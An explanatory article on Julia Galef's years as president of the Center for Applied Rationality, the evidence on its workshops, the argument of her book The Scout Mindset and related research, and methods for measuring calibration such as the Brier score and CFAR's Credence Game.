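# Julia Galef, the Center for Applied Rationality and The Scout Mindset

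## Galef's work at CFAR, 2012 to 2016

Julia Galef is an American writer and speaker on how people reason and why they so often do it badly. In 2012 she and three others founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. She was its president until the end of 2016. In 2021 she published *The Scout Mindset*, a book for general readers about wanting to see things as they are rather than as one wishes they were. Two ideas from the workshops carried over into the book. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered, usually without awareness, by what a person wants to be true. Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right.

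### Before CFAR

Galef took a degree in statistics at Columbia University in 2005 and then worked for several years as a researcher for social scientists there and at two other universities, Harvard and MIT. For one of those years she wrote Harvard Business School case studies about international economics. She started a PhD in economics, decided that she didn't want an academic career, and went back to New York to work as a freelance journalist. In *About Me*, Galef says she became interested in "mental technologies", ways of thinking that help people improve the world, such as the Golden Rule and the randomised controlled trial. She thought psychologists now understood human irrationality well enough for somebody to start building tools against it.

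Galef was then publicly active in the skeptics' movement, a loose network of groups that promote science education and critical thinking. She sat on the board of the New York City Skeptics, moderated panels at skeptics' conferences and lectured to secular student groups, according to *Julia Galef*, a Scientific American contributor page from those years. In 2010 she and the philosopher of science Massimo Pigliucci launched the New York City Skeptics' podcast, *Rationally Speaking*, which she hosted throughout her time at CFAR.

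### How CFAR grew out of MIRI

CFAR grew out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky also started LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and its failures. Yudkowsky found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it, and in 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to find a way around this. Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists a week-long "minicamp" on rationality in late May 2011, a longer boot camp that summer, and in July the legal papers for a new nonprofit, at first named the Feynman Foundation. The nonprofit took its present name a year later.

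In late 2011, Galef heard from friends of friends who had funding to start an organisation for improving human rationality. After a few meetings, they invited her to move to Berkeley and co-found it. A later profile, *Julia Galef thinks we should be more like scouts instead of soldiers* (2022), says the founders met through LessWrong. Both can be true, since the friends of friends were LessWrong people. Wallace (2021), in *58 minutes with … Julia Galef*, lists the other three cofounders as Salamon, a mathematician; Andrew Critch, a research scientist; and Michael Smith, a maths and science educator who also goes by Valentine.

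MIRI provided CFAR's original funding, and the two groups shared an office. CFAR became financially and legally independent towards the end of 2012. Salamon came to the project from AI risk and Galef from public science education, but this made little practical difference for the first few years because both wanted to build the same thing.

### What Galef did there

Galef was president, while Salamon was executive director and handled at least some of the dealings with funders. In a fundraising appeal that Galef wrote with Salamon, Smith and Kenzi Amodei in December 2013, CFAR reported five salaried staff on $3,500 a month each, fixed costs of about $40,000 a month, almost no savings, and a $30,000 loan due in March. A full workshop cleared about $25,000. At that rate, CFAR needed about nineteen workshops a year to cover its fixed costs, but it ran seven in 2013. In the comments under the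 appeal, Galef explained that CFAR had no programmers on staff, so they were updating the donation thermometer by hand about once a day.

Galef was also the person journalists tended to meet. She told the New York Times Magazine that Facebook had hired CFAR to teach a workshop and that the Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to skip university, had asked for classes (Kahn, *The Happiness Code*, 2016). A science journalist who attended a workshop while reporting a 2014 story for Discover was impressed by how readily Galef questioned her own beliefs. *Learning to Think Like a Scout*, an interview with Galef in The Last Word on Nothing from the time of *The Scout Mindset*, opens with that recollection.

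### What the workshops taught

CFAR based its work on research into cognitive biases, which are systematic errors that shift people's judgements in a predictable direction rather than at random. A standard example is anchoring, in which people who see an irrelevant number before estimating something give estimates closer to that number.

CFAR wanted to improve both epistemic rationality, which means forming accurate beliefs, and instrumental rationality, which means choosing actions that achieve one's goals. A person can easily have one without the other. Someone who knows that a toothache will get worse but doesn't ring the dentist has an accurate belief and a bad plan. Someone who saves diligently for a degree, unaware that no employer wants it, is acting effectively on a false belief. CFAR's own description of epistemic rationality stressed hard cases, where data are scarce, where conventional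 wisdom is wrong, or where "motivated cognition is tempting".

A standard workshop in 2013 lasted four and a half days and cost $3,900. Usually 25 to 30 participants attended, and they lived on site. By the end of that year, about 350 people had attended a workshop, including engineers from Google and Facebook, startup founders and scientists. CFAR was pleased to have also reached people beyond LessWrong's readership, among them a police officer, a local politician and a Spanish teacher.

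One class on the epistemic side, "inner simulator", dealt with the gap between what people say they believe and what they expect to happen. CFAR deliberately kept religion and politics out of it. The example was a potted plant that you are thinking of giving your mother. Instead of considering whether it is a nice present in theory, you picture her unwrapping it and notice what expression you expect to see on her face.

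Goal factoring was on the instrumental side. Wallace describes it as breaking a goal into smaller pieces, and it works best on something a person already does without being sure why. For example, a man might drag himself to a gym at six in the morning three times a week and hate it. He begins by writing down everything he gets from going, which includes fitness, time with a friend and the feeling of being a disciplined person. For each entry, he asks whether he could get the same thing more easily another way. He could stay fit by cycling to work, and breakfast would be a better way to see his friend than adjacent treadmills. He then imagines having made the swap and notices whether he feels relief or loss, a step people are likely to skip. A feeling of loss means that the list is missing something. Perhaps the gym is his one hour out of the house before the children wake up. He adds that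 hour to the list and tries again, and he may well keep going to the gym, now knowing why.

The exercise is a form of instrumental rationality because its benefit is a better plan. But it only works if the man is honest about his motives, including the unflattering ones, and that requires accurate beliefs about himself.

Teaching accuracy directly was harder. The staff threw away more than a dozen versions of their class on Bayesian reasoning (adjusting one's confidence in proportion to new evidence) before they had one they liked. They said this was because few people feel a need for more accurate beliefs the way they feel a need to stop procrastinating, and because there was less existing material to borrow. One donor pledged $23,000 for more work in this area. Hoffman's *CFAR - Second Impression and a Bleg* lists what CFAR agreed to do in return, including three more online randomised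 experiments on epistemic techniques, an in-person randomised trial of one, and participation in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournament, the Good Judgment Project. The need for such a pledge suggests that accuracy was not the main focus of the curriculum.

### What CFAR measured

When asked whether they were glad they came, workshop participants gave an average answer of 9.3 out of 10. Some also reported lasting changes. Ben Kuhn, who attended in May 2013, wrote a year later that he used to forget appointments and leave important tasks to the last minute, but now hardly ever did. Satisfaction is weak evidence that the workshops improved people's thinking, though, because people who have paid $3,900 and spent four days making friends will mostly be glad they came either way.

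CFAR ran one randomised comparison, for its 2012 minicamps, in which it admitted 15 applicants at random and kept 17 others as controls. A year later it found no upward trend in income, happiness or exercise. Two short questionnaire scales did show significant gains: emotional stability (p = .002) and general self-efficacy, the belief that one can solve the problems one meets (p = .007). CFAR concluded that "the jury is still out", which seems right. The team tested many outcomes, which made it more likely that some would look significant by luck. Under the usual strict correction for multiple tests, the emotional stability result stays significant only if CFAR ran no more than 25 tests, and the self-efficacy result only if it ran no more than seven. The null results are weak evidence too, because a simple comparison of two groups this small can reliably detect only an effect of about a full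 standard deviation, which would be very large for a long weekend.

For its next attempt, CFAR dropped the control group to get a bigger sample. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, CFAR researcher Dan Keys surveyed people who attended workshops from February 2014 to April 2015, about a week before their workshop and again about a year after. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 (69%) completed the second. Their average age was about 27.

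Keys reports effect sizes as *d*, the average change divided by the spread of scores before the workshop. A *d* of 0.3 would lift a person from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd. These are the main results:

| Measure | Effect size (*d*) | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | yes |
| Emotions help more than hinder | 0.41 | yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | yes |
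| Rate of picking up useful techniques | 0.34 | yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | yes |
| General self-efficacy | 0.16 | yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | yes |
| Logic puzzle (disjunctive reasoning) | 0.19 | no |
| Income | 0.05 | no |
| Openness to experience | 0.01 | no |
| Hours worked | -0.10 | no |

In the full results, 13 of the 24 measures improved significantly, though the effects were small. Chance alone would produce about one significant improvement. Self-efficacy and emotional stability, the two scales that changed in the randomised 2012 trial, changed again in this larger survey. That agreement is the best evidence that the workshops themselves had an effect.

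The study offers almost no evidence about biases. Keys tested for calibration, anchoring, framing (giving different answers to the same choice worded differently) and disjunctive reasoning. Half the participants got each question before the workshop and the other half after, so that nobody saw the same question twice, but this split the sample in two. Keys couldn't detect a significant bias in calibration, anchoring or framing even in people who had not yet attended, so the study couldn't measure whether the workshop reduced those biases. In the disjunctive reasoning question, Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married, but you have to work through both cases to see it. Before the workshop 34% got it right, and after it 43%, a difference well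 within chance for samples this size. Keys acknowledged that the study did not focus on participants' epistemics, which is a large gap for an organisation set up to make people's thinking more accurate.

A before-and-after comparison can't show on its own that the workshop caused the changes, and Keys spent much of the write-up on rival explanations. He dealt with some of them pretty well. If the non-respondents had not changed at all, the effects would shrink by only about a third. Ordinary maturing is too slow to explain the results, since conscientiousness rises by about 0.03 a year among people in their twenties and Keys found a rise of 0.24.

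All the measures with significant gains were self-reports, so it is hard to rule out that the workshop taught people which answers sound good. Keys himself advised putting less stock in two results for this reason, planning for obstacles (part of the projects scale) and having helpful emotions, which appear in the top two rows of the table.

The other worry is regression to the mean. People may sign up for a self-improvement workshop when life is going unusually badly, then drift back to normal whatever they do. Keys had some evidence against this. Many participants booked months ahead, which gave them time to recover before the first survey. He also asked five CFAR staff, without telling them why, whether people tended to arrive at a high or a low point, and their answers averaged almost exactly neutral. But five colleagues' impressions are weak evidence. People surveyed after six months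 had improved as much as people surveyed after fifteen, which counts against slow personal growth as the cause but doesn't rule out a quick rebound from a bad patch.

A control group would have addressed most of these problems. Keys did not use one because of the cost, since CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to come and then keep them from attending for a year.

### Open Philanthropy's assessment

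The most detailed outside judgement of CFAR in Galef's time came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good). In July 2016 it gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years. Open Philanthropy wrote in its explanation of the grant, *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, that CFAR's management and operations were "below the standards that we normally expect from our grantees" and had improved only a little over the previous two years. It did not say whose management it meant.

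Open Philanthropy funded CFAR despite its organizational problems, and gave most of the money to fix them through higher salaries, an operations hire and outside accountants. It did so because CFAR had drawn talented people into causes Open Philanthropy cared about, above all AI risk. It credited the workshops with a significant part in the founding of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, and a CFAR-run summer programme with finding researchers for MIRI. It also cited the founder of Wave, a company that cuts the cost of sending money abroad, who called CFAR influential in Wave's success. By 2018, after Galef had left, Open Philanthropy judged that CFAR had "largely met its milestones for organizational improvement".

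This was a favourable assessment of CFAR as a recruiter. The case for the grant did not address whether participants came to hold more accurate beliefs, which was what Galef had moved across the country to work on.

### The departure

In February 2016, while still president, Galef gave a TEDx talk called "Why you think you're right — even if you're wrong". In it she contrasted soldier mindset, the motivation to defend what one already believes or wants to believe, with scout mindset, the motivation to see what is really there. She later organised the book around this contrast. By the time of the talk, she had come to see motivation, more than ignorance of biases, as the main obstacle to good judgement.

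Galef stepped down at the end of that year. Salamon moved from executive director to president, and Pete Michaud became executive director. CFAR announced a new focus on AI safety the same month.

Galef (2017) publicly announced that she had left CFAR's presidency in a Facebook post on 28 February 2017, *I'm overdue for a career update!* She planned to work next on a book about "accuracy-motivated cognition", or scout mindset, and on the Update Project, which aimed to help influential people compare and revise their views on important questions. That September, she was working for Open Philanthropy on an investigation of why experts disagree, according to 80,000 Hours' *Julia Galef on making humanity more rational, what EA does wrong* (2017).

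Later biographical accounts generally say that Galef left CFAR to concentrate on writing, which would mean that she had at least planned the book before she left. According to the 2022 profile, she left in 2016 and then turned to the book. The Facebook post is consistent with both versions, since it describes the book as work ahead but doesn't say whether she had already started. She had presented the book's central idea on stage ten months before she left.

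## Motivated reasoning: from teaching biases to changing motives

By the time Galef left CFAR, she had changed her mind about why people reason badly. In Clearer Thinking's *Scout and Soldier Mindsets* (2021), a podcast interview from the week her book came out, she called her original view "naive". She had assumed that if CFAR taught people about cognitive biases and logical fallacies, they would reason better. But she kept seeing people on internet forums accuse each other of bias without checking themselves for it. She came to think that the bottleneck was motivation, and that people need both to know how to reason and to want to use that knowledge on their own beliefs.

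CFAR's staff had run into something similar when they tried to teach Bayesian reasoning. But CFAR has no measurements showing that teaching people about biases fails, because its 2015 survey wasn't sensitive enough to tell. Galef's conclusion rests mainly on years of watching people argue.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger from the same LessWrong community, read *The Scout Mindset* as Galef's attempt to write down what she learned at CFAR. In his view, nearly all the biases psychologists have catalogued are curiosities, and only confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes, does serious damage. Telling people to avoid it doesn't work, so the book is mostly about emotions and identity. Alexander knows Galef personally and was partly reading between the lines, but his version matches her own account. He concluded that if clear thinking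 depends on being able to admit fault and tolerate feeling bad, teaching it is probably about as hard as any other kind of personal growth.

### Scout mindset and soldier mindset

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described motivated reasoning with two questions. When people want a claim to be true, they ask "Can I believe this?" and look for any reason to accept it, but when they want it to be false, they ask "Must I believe this?" and look for a reason to reject it. Lovett (2022), in *Objectivity or Advocacy?*, gives the example of a cheese lover who reads that cheese is bad for you and looks for flaws in the article, but would have believed an article praising cheese without checking it. Motives also affect which evidence people collect. Someone who expects a colleague to criticize a draft may never show it to them, even though the comments would be useful.

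Galef calls motivated reasoning "soldier mindset". A scout, by contrast, asks only "Is it true?", because a scout's job is to draw an accurate map that includes bad news as well as good.

Nobody is purely a scout or a soldier. Almost everyone is a scout when looking up the address of an appointment, because a wrong address has immediate consequences and nobody has feelings about which address is right. Politics is the opposite case, because a mistaken opinion doesn't directly harm the person who holds it, and agreeing with friends feels good. Deciding whether to leave a partner falls in between, because the right answer matters a lot but leaving means having a horrible conversation soon.

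Neither intelligence nor knowledge of biases guarantees scout mindset. Clever people can build better defences of bad decisions. According to *Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"*, a chapter-by-chapter summary, Galef points out that even scientists who study cognitive biases have a record of soldier mindset.

The nearest academic idea is the psychologist Jonathan Baron's actively open-minded thinking, which requires a thorough enough search for evidence that doesn't favour one conclusion, and confidence that fits what the search turned up. Lovett considers this a more theoretically sophisticated version of scout mindset. Baron focuses more on how a person looks for and weighs evidence, while Galef focuses more on what the person wants. Somebody could badly want the truth and still stop looking too soon. Psychologists had been writing about accuracy as a motive since at least the 1980s, and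 in 2021 Galef added an argument that ordinary people would be better off with a stronger desire for it.

### The argument of the book

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Soldier mindset gives people things they need. It offers comfort, self-esteem and morale, and it helps them to persuade others, look good and belong.
2. People overrate these benefits, which arrive immediately, and underrate the benefits of accuracy, which mostly arrive later.
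3. They could usually get the same benefits without deceiving themselves.
4. So most people would gain by moving some way towards scout mindset.

Galef argues that being honest with themselves is in people's own interest, and she deliberately avoids calling it a moral duty. Her case therefore depends on whether people really do misjudge what they gain and lose by deceiving themselves.

Her main reason for thinking so is present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever happens soonest. It leads people to eat a cupcake or put off an essay, and Galef argues that it affects beliefs in the same way. Admitting a mistake hurts now, while the benefit of not repeating it comes later.

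Much of the book is about getting the benefits of motivated reasoning without deceiving yourself. In one story, Galef has been inconsiderate to a friend and spends a week telling herself that she needn't apologise, because the friend probably didn't notice or has probably forgiven her. Then she asks herself how she would apologise if she had to. She drafts an apology she could bear to make, realises that her friend would be pleased to hear it, and now finds it easy to decide whether to apologise. She had been arguing against the apology because she dreaded it, and having a plan removed most of that dread.

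The evidence for this part of the argument is thinner than the stories suggest. Galef's best-known example is Jeff Bezos, who gave Amazon about a 30% chance of success and started it anyway because he could live with failure. Bezos is a good counterexample to the idea that founders need false certainty, but Galef chose him from among people who succeeded, so his case can't show whether founders generally do better or worse without it. She also argues that the research linking self-deception to happiness is too poor to rely on. If she is right, that removes an objection, but it doesn't show that scouts are happier.

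### Caplan's objection

The economist Bryan Caplan's theory of "rational irrationality" challenges the claim that people overrate self-deception. As Galef explains it, the theory is that people are already good at unconsciously choosing just enough accuracy to serve their goals. For example, a voter's opinion on tariffs won't change tariff policy, so being wrong does her no harm, but disagreeing with everybody she knows could harm her a great deal. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies political disagreement, made a similar argument about climate change in the Scientific American article *Why Smart People Are Vulnerable to Putting Tribe Before Truth*. Galef concedes that if people already strike this balance well, she doesn't have much to offer them.

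She replies that there is little reason to expect people to strike the balance well. Present bias already distorts their other choices, and human instincts developed in a world with fewer options, where an accurate picture was less useful than it is now. A false belief also leads to others in ways that are hard to foresee. Her example is a man who flatters himself that he is very attractive. To explain why women don't want to date him, he decides that women are shallow. When friends tell him this isn't true, he concludes that people lie about such things to be polite, and he stops trusting his friends' advice.

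Voters gain nothing directly from being accurate about politics, so Galef bases her case for accuracy there on habit. She thinks someone who practises admitting error about tariffs will find it easier to admit error about a business plan or a marriage.

The reply works well for private decisions, where people eventually suffer the consequences of their own false beliefs, but it is weaker for politics. Galef observes that the same person can be a scout about addresses and a soldier about elections, which suggests that these habits don't transfer easily from one subject to another. She claims only that people use scout mindset less than they should, not that it helps every time.

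### Lovett's objection

Galef also argues that scout mindset helps advocates. Her example is the Humane League, an animal rights group that used to picket laboratories. When the group checked its results, it found that the pickets rarely worked and saved few animals when they did. It therefore switched to pressing agricultural companies for better conditions and helped far more animals.

Lovett, a psychologist who reviews disability documentation, accepts that accuracy sometimes helps an advocate but is not persuaded that it generally does. He describes a single mother who has failed the exam she needs to become a teacher's aide. She could retake it with special arrangements if a psychologist diagnosed a learning disability. If a client in her position had only average test scores, an accurate report would not get her the arrangements, but a slanted one might.

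A psychologist who sincerely believes in the disability will probably write a more convincing report than one who knows the truth and misleads, and will sleep better afterwards. Galef herself lists persuasion among the benefits of soldier mindset. This limits one reply that could be made for her, that the psychologist can know the truth and still write a misleading report, which would make this a case against honesty with others more than against accurate beliefs. Lovett wants psychologists to be scouts anyway, for ethical reasons. He thinks objectivity should come first even when it disadvantages the client.

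### Thought experiments for catching bias

Motivated reasoning is hard to notice because it feels like ordinary reasoning. Galef compares it to a card trick called forcing. A magician puts down two cards and asks you to point to one. If you point to the card he wants you to have, he says it's yours. If you point to the other one, he says he'll take that one away. You see only one of these responses, so you don't notice that you would have ended up with the same card either way.

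Her remedy is to imagine the other version. The book has five tests:

- Double standard: would I judge another person or group this way for doing the same thing?
- Outsider: if somebody else were dropped into my situation, what would I expect them to do?
- Conformity: would I still hold this view if other people stopped holding it? Barack Obama did something like this to his advisers. When one agreed with him, he would pretend to have changed his mind and ask the adviser to explain the view.
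- Selective skeptic: how credible would I find this evidence if it supported the other side?
- Status quo bias: if my present situation were not already the status quo, would I choose it?

Suppose a baker owns two shops, and the second has lost money for two years. Her accountant's latest figures are bad again, but she tells herself they don't count because they cover a wet autumn when nobody was out shopping.

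For the selective skeptic test, she imagines that the figures from the same wet autumn had shown a small profit. She wouldn't have thrown them out because of the weather. She would have taken them straight to the bank, so the rain isn't really why she is ignoring the actual figures.

For the status quo test, she imagines that she has only one shop, plus the money the other one ties up, and that somebody offers her a lease on that street at that rent. She finds she wouldn't even go to the viewing.

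The baker has learned that her reasons for staying were not the ones she had been giving, but this doesn't prove that she should close the shop. She may owe a year's rent if she leaves, and she has two employees to think about. Galef is clear that the tests can't show which decision is right.

The tests can also give false alarms. Alexander points out that people *should* demand more evidence for unlikely claims. It is sensible to believe a friend who reports a coyote in the California hills but question her if she reports a polar bear. The tests also depend on the person imagining the other case honestly, and that person has a motive to cheat. Galef advises picturing the scene in detail and observing your reaction, because it is too easy to ask the question in words and give yourself the answer you like.

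### Holding identity lightly

Some beliefs are harder to examine because they have become part of a person's identity, so criticism of the belief feels like criticism of the person. Galef thinks this tends to happen when people feel proud of a belief or under attack for it. Signs include irritation when someone criticises the ideology, pleasure when its opponents are embarrassed, and arguments over who counts as a true member.

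Galef recommends holding political and religious identities lightly rather than giving them up. This means using the label as a description, "not a flag to be waved proudly". A vegetarian can call herself one because she doesn't eat meat and still be open to a study that finds health benefits in fish. One check is the ideological Turing test, in which you try to explain an opposing view so well that listeners can't tell you from someone who believes it. It tests both your knowledge of the view and whether you can explain it without sneering.

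Galef does encourage one identity, that of a scout. People who take pride in changing their minds get an immediate reward for doing so, which offsets the immediate pain. Her examples include the scientist Bethany Brookshire, who wrote in a viral post that men addressed her as "Ms." and women as "Dr." Brookshire then checked her emails, found that men were more likely to use "Dr.", and published a correction. Galef also advises spending time with people who admire others for changing their minds.

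This advice carries a risk that Galef identifies elsewhere in the book, where she writes that a major obstacle to scout mindset is "our conviction that we're already in it". Someone who is proud of being a scout has one more reason not to notice their own soldier mindset. As a safeguard, she asks readers to recall specific times they were in soldier mindset. If they can't, she thinks the most likely explanation is poor self-awareness.

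### Does reasoning ability make partisans worse?

Galef argues that on politically charged subjects, more knowledge tends to push people further apart. The best-known experiment behind ideas like this is in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). The researchers gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and then showed each person a small table of made-up results. Some people saw results on whether a skin cream helped a rash, and others on whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. The researchers swapped the column headings at random, so the same numbers could support either answer.

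The table was meant to be hard. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* has an example of this kind:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so these figures favour gun control. At a glance they seem to show the opposite, because crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and only 107 without, but more of the cities had gun control.

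In the experiment, 59% of people got the answer wrong. On the skin cream question, numerate people did much better than the rest, whatever their politics. On the gun question, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited the person's side. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side than when it contradicted it. Among less numerate partisans, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their reasoning skills selectively, working through the numbers when the easy answer is unwelcome and stopping early when it is welcome.

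The difference between those two gaps is 20 points, with a margin of error of 16 either way. The true difference could therefore be as small as 4 points or as large as 36, and most later attempts to replicate it have failed. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one successful replication (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. One of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, had 1,114 participants and found no meaningful difference between Democrats and Republicans on tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

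Kahan had attributed earlier failures to small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, after confirming with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough. They used the original numbers and five subjects: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. But more numerate people did better whether or not the answer suited their politics, and the partisan gap was no larger among them. On gun control, the original subject, the gap was 19 points among the less numerate and 2 among the more numerate.

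Any partisan gap could also reflect people's prior beliefs rather than loyalty to a party. A person with good grounds for thinking that gun control works can reasonably doubt a table suggesting otherwise. Stagnaro and colleagues asked people what they believed beforehand and adjusted for it. Prior beliefs had an effect of about 6 points, but an 8-point effect of political identity remained.

So the claim that better reasoners are more partisan is probably wrong, at least for this task. Galef needs only the weaker claim that being good at reasoning doesn't cure motivated reasoning. The newer study supports that, since numeracy didn't change the partisan gap. But skill also made people more accurate even when they disliked the answer, which counts somewhat against the idea that motivation is *the* bottleneck.

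Research on open-mindedness has produced a similar puzzle. Kahan and Corbin (2016), in *A Note on the Perverse Effects of Actively Open-minded Thinking*, found that Democrats and Republicans who scored higher on open-minded thinking were further apart on whether humans cause climate change. Baron (2017), in *Comment on Kahan and Corbin*, objected that people who use their abilities to defend a favoured position are by definition not thinking in an actively open-minded way. The questionnaire may be part of the problem, because people can sincerely describe themselves as open-minded without behaving that way. Another possibility is that some high scorers have already thought the matter through. In three studies, Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson (2025), in *Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking*, found that people who scored high on intellectual virtues favoured their own side more but also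 judged its arguments more accurately.

### Can people learn it?

Teaching people about biases seems to work slightly better than Galef's account suggests. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. The average effect was small, at 0.26 standard deviations. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and in most of them participants were tested on the same sort of task they had been taught.

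There is some evidence that the benefit of training can carry over to other decisions. Researchers gave 290 graduate students one session of training against confirmation bias. The students also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing that it tested the training. Those who happened to do the training first were 29% less likely to choose the worse answer that confirmed their hypothesis. But the students had no career or friendship at stake, and Galef worries about what people do when such things are at stake.

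Other trials have tried to make people more open-minded in general. *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation* (Dolan, 2025) describes two experiments by Mikey Biddlestone and colleagues, with 462 and 464 people. Half read a short message about five pitfalls, such as overconfidence and looking only for supporting evidence. They then scored higher on open-minded thinking and were better at telling real headlines from fake ones. The questionnaire scores are not very impressive, since participants had just read that closed-minded thinking was bad. The headline results are harder to fake. But the message also warned readers about manipulative content online, and that warning alone might have helped.

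*Motivating Open-Mindedness and Intellectual Humility in Adolescence* (2026) comes closer to Galef's idea because it targets motives directly. In this field experiment with 392 high school students, some did a five-minute exercise that connected open-mindedness with their own values and with helping others. Those students read more about the opposing view and showed more awareness of the limits of their own. Their reading choices are better evidence than their self-descriptions. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, a randomised experiment with 400 people, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) found that a structured conversation with an AI could raise intellectual humility, which many psychologists had regarded as a fixed trait.

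It is unclear how much any of this improves people's judgement. In *Improving Misinformation Discernment through Training In Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Overconfidence Reduction*, Mendonça and Gonçalves-Sá (2026) proposed a new trial because they thought causal evidence was still lacking.

Nobody seems to have published a trial of the book's methods, neither the five thought experiments nor the advice about identity. One obstacle is the lack of a properly validated measure of scout mindset. *Developing a psychological scale to measure scout mindset*, a small project on the Effective Altruism Forum, tested two questionnaires and got 102 responses from Cambridge undergraduates and a Facebook group of parents. The students scored higher on both, which the write-up presents as a sign that the questionnaires work. But that assumes well-educated people are better scouts, an assumption Galef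 spends a chapter warning against.

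## Calibration: matching confidence to accuracy

Calibration is much easier to measure than scout mindset. You write down a set of claims, say how likely you think each one is, and later check which were true. If you are well calibrated, about 60% of the claims you gave a 60% chance will turn out to be true, and about 90% of those you gave a 90% chance.

Calibration is different from both knowledge and caution. A quiz champion who gets 95% of the answers right but feels certain of every one is overconfident, while a beginner who gets 55% right and says "55%" is well calibrated. Someone who says "60%" about claims that turn out true nine times in ten is underconfident, which is also a calibration error. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found underconfidence in 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, according to *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025).

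### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities a person stated and the outcomes, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better.

Suppose someone holds ten claims at 80%, and six turn out to be true. The gap is 0.2 for each true claim and 0.8 for each false one, so the score is:

(6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) / 10 = (0.24 + 2.56) / 10 = 0.28

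Stating 60% for each claim would have scored 0.24, and stating 50% for each, which amounts to admitting complete ignorance, would have scored 0.25. Both scores are better than the actual one, even though this person was right more often than not.

A calibrated person's forecasts can also be useless. In a city where it rains on 30 days out of 100, one forecaster might say "30%" every morning. Another might say "60%" on 40 of the days, when it rains 24 times, and "10%" on the other 60, when it rains six times. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps you decide whether to take an umbrella. The second also has the better Brier score, 0.15 compared with 0.21. The second forecaster's advantage is in what researchers call resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

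### From the Credence Game to the book

CFAR was teaching calibration from its first year. In spring 2012 Critch, Alexei Andreev and Zachary Alethia built the Credence Game, a simple computer game that CFAR then used in its workshops. ("Credence" means strength of belief as a percentage.) The player sees a question with two possible answers, such as which of two very rich people was richer, picks one, and says how sure they are. Critch, in *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR*, gives the points for each level of confidence, and works out what a player who is right 70% of the time would average:

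| Stated confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong | Average if right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +26 | -32 | 9 |
| 70% | +49 | -74 | 12 |
| 80% | +68 | -132 | 8 |
| 90% | +85 | -232 | -10 |
| 99% | +99 | -564 | -100 |

This player, who is right 70% of the time, scores best by saying "70%", but only because the scoring is carefully designed. If the game added 20 points for a right answer and subtracted 20 for a wrong one at 70% confidence, and 49 points at 99% confidence, the same player would average 8 points for saying "70%" and nearly 20 for saying "99%", and would therefore gain by overstating their confidence.

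The points measure information. If *p* is the probability a player gave to the true answer, the score is 100 × log₂(2*p*). A player who always says "50%" scores zero, even if well calibrated. The Brier score would also reward honesty, but it has a maximum penalty, so being wrong at 99.999% is penalized hardly more than being wrong at 99%. Critch wanted a rule that would strongly discourage claims of absolute certainty without good reason.

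In the book, Galef replaced the game with a pencil-and-paper quiz. Her *Calibration practice questions* contains a version with forty questions on animals, historical figures, national populations and science. For each answer, readers circle a confidence level of 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% or 95%, then work out how often they were right at each level.

The quiz teaches the idea well but measures any one reader's calibration only roughly. Forty questions spread over five confidence levels leaves about eight per level, and a perfectly calibrated person could easily get anywhere from four to all eight right at the 75% level. Unlike the game, the quiz also doesn't reward resolution, so someone who guessed every answer and always circled 55% would look pretty well calibrated.

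### The equivalent bet

A trivia quiz can test calibration only if people can put a number on how sure they feel. For those who can't, Galef adapted a method from Douglas Hubbard, a writer on measurement and decisions. You compare a bet on your belief with a bet whose odds you know, and adjust the known odds until you have no preference between the two bets.

In the book's example, you choose between two bets for the same prize. You win the first if self-driving cars are on the market within a year, and the second if you draw the winning ball from a box.

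1. The box holds four balls, one of which wins. You would rather draw a ball, so you think the cars have less than a 25% chance.
2. The box holds eight balls, one of which wins. Now you would rather bet on the cars, so you think their chance is above 12.5%.
3. The box holds six balls, one of which wins. If you can't decide, your confidence is about 17%.

CFAR had the same idea in 2012. Critch explained that being 90% confident that Joe is at a party means preferring to bet that he is there than to bet on a roulette wheel where 89% of the slots win.

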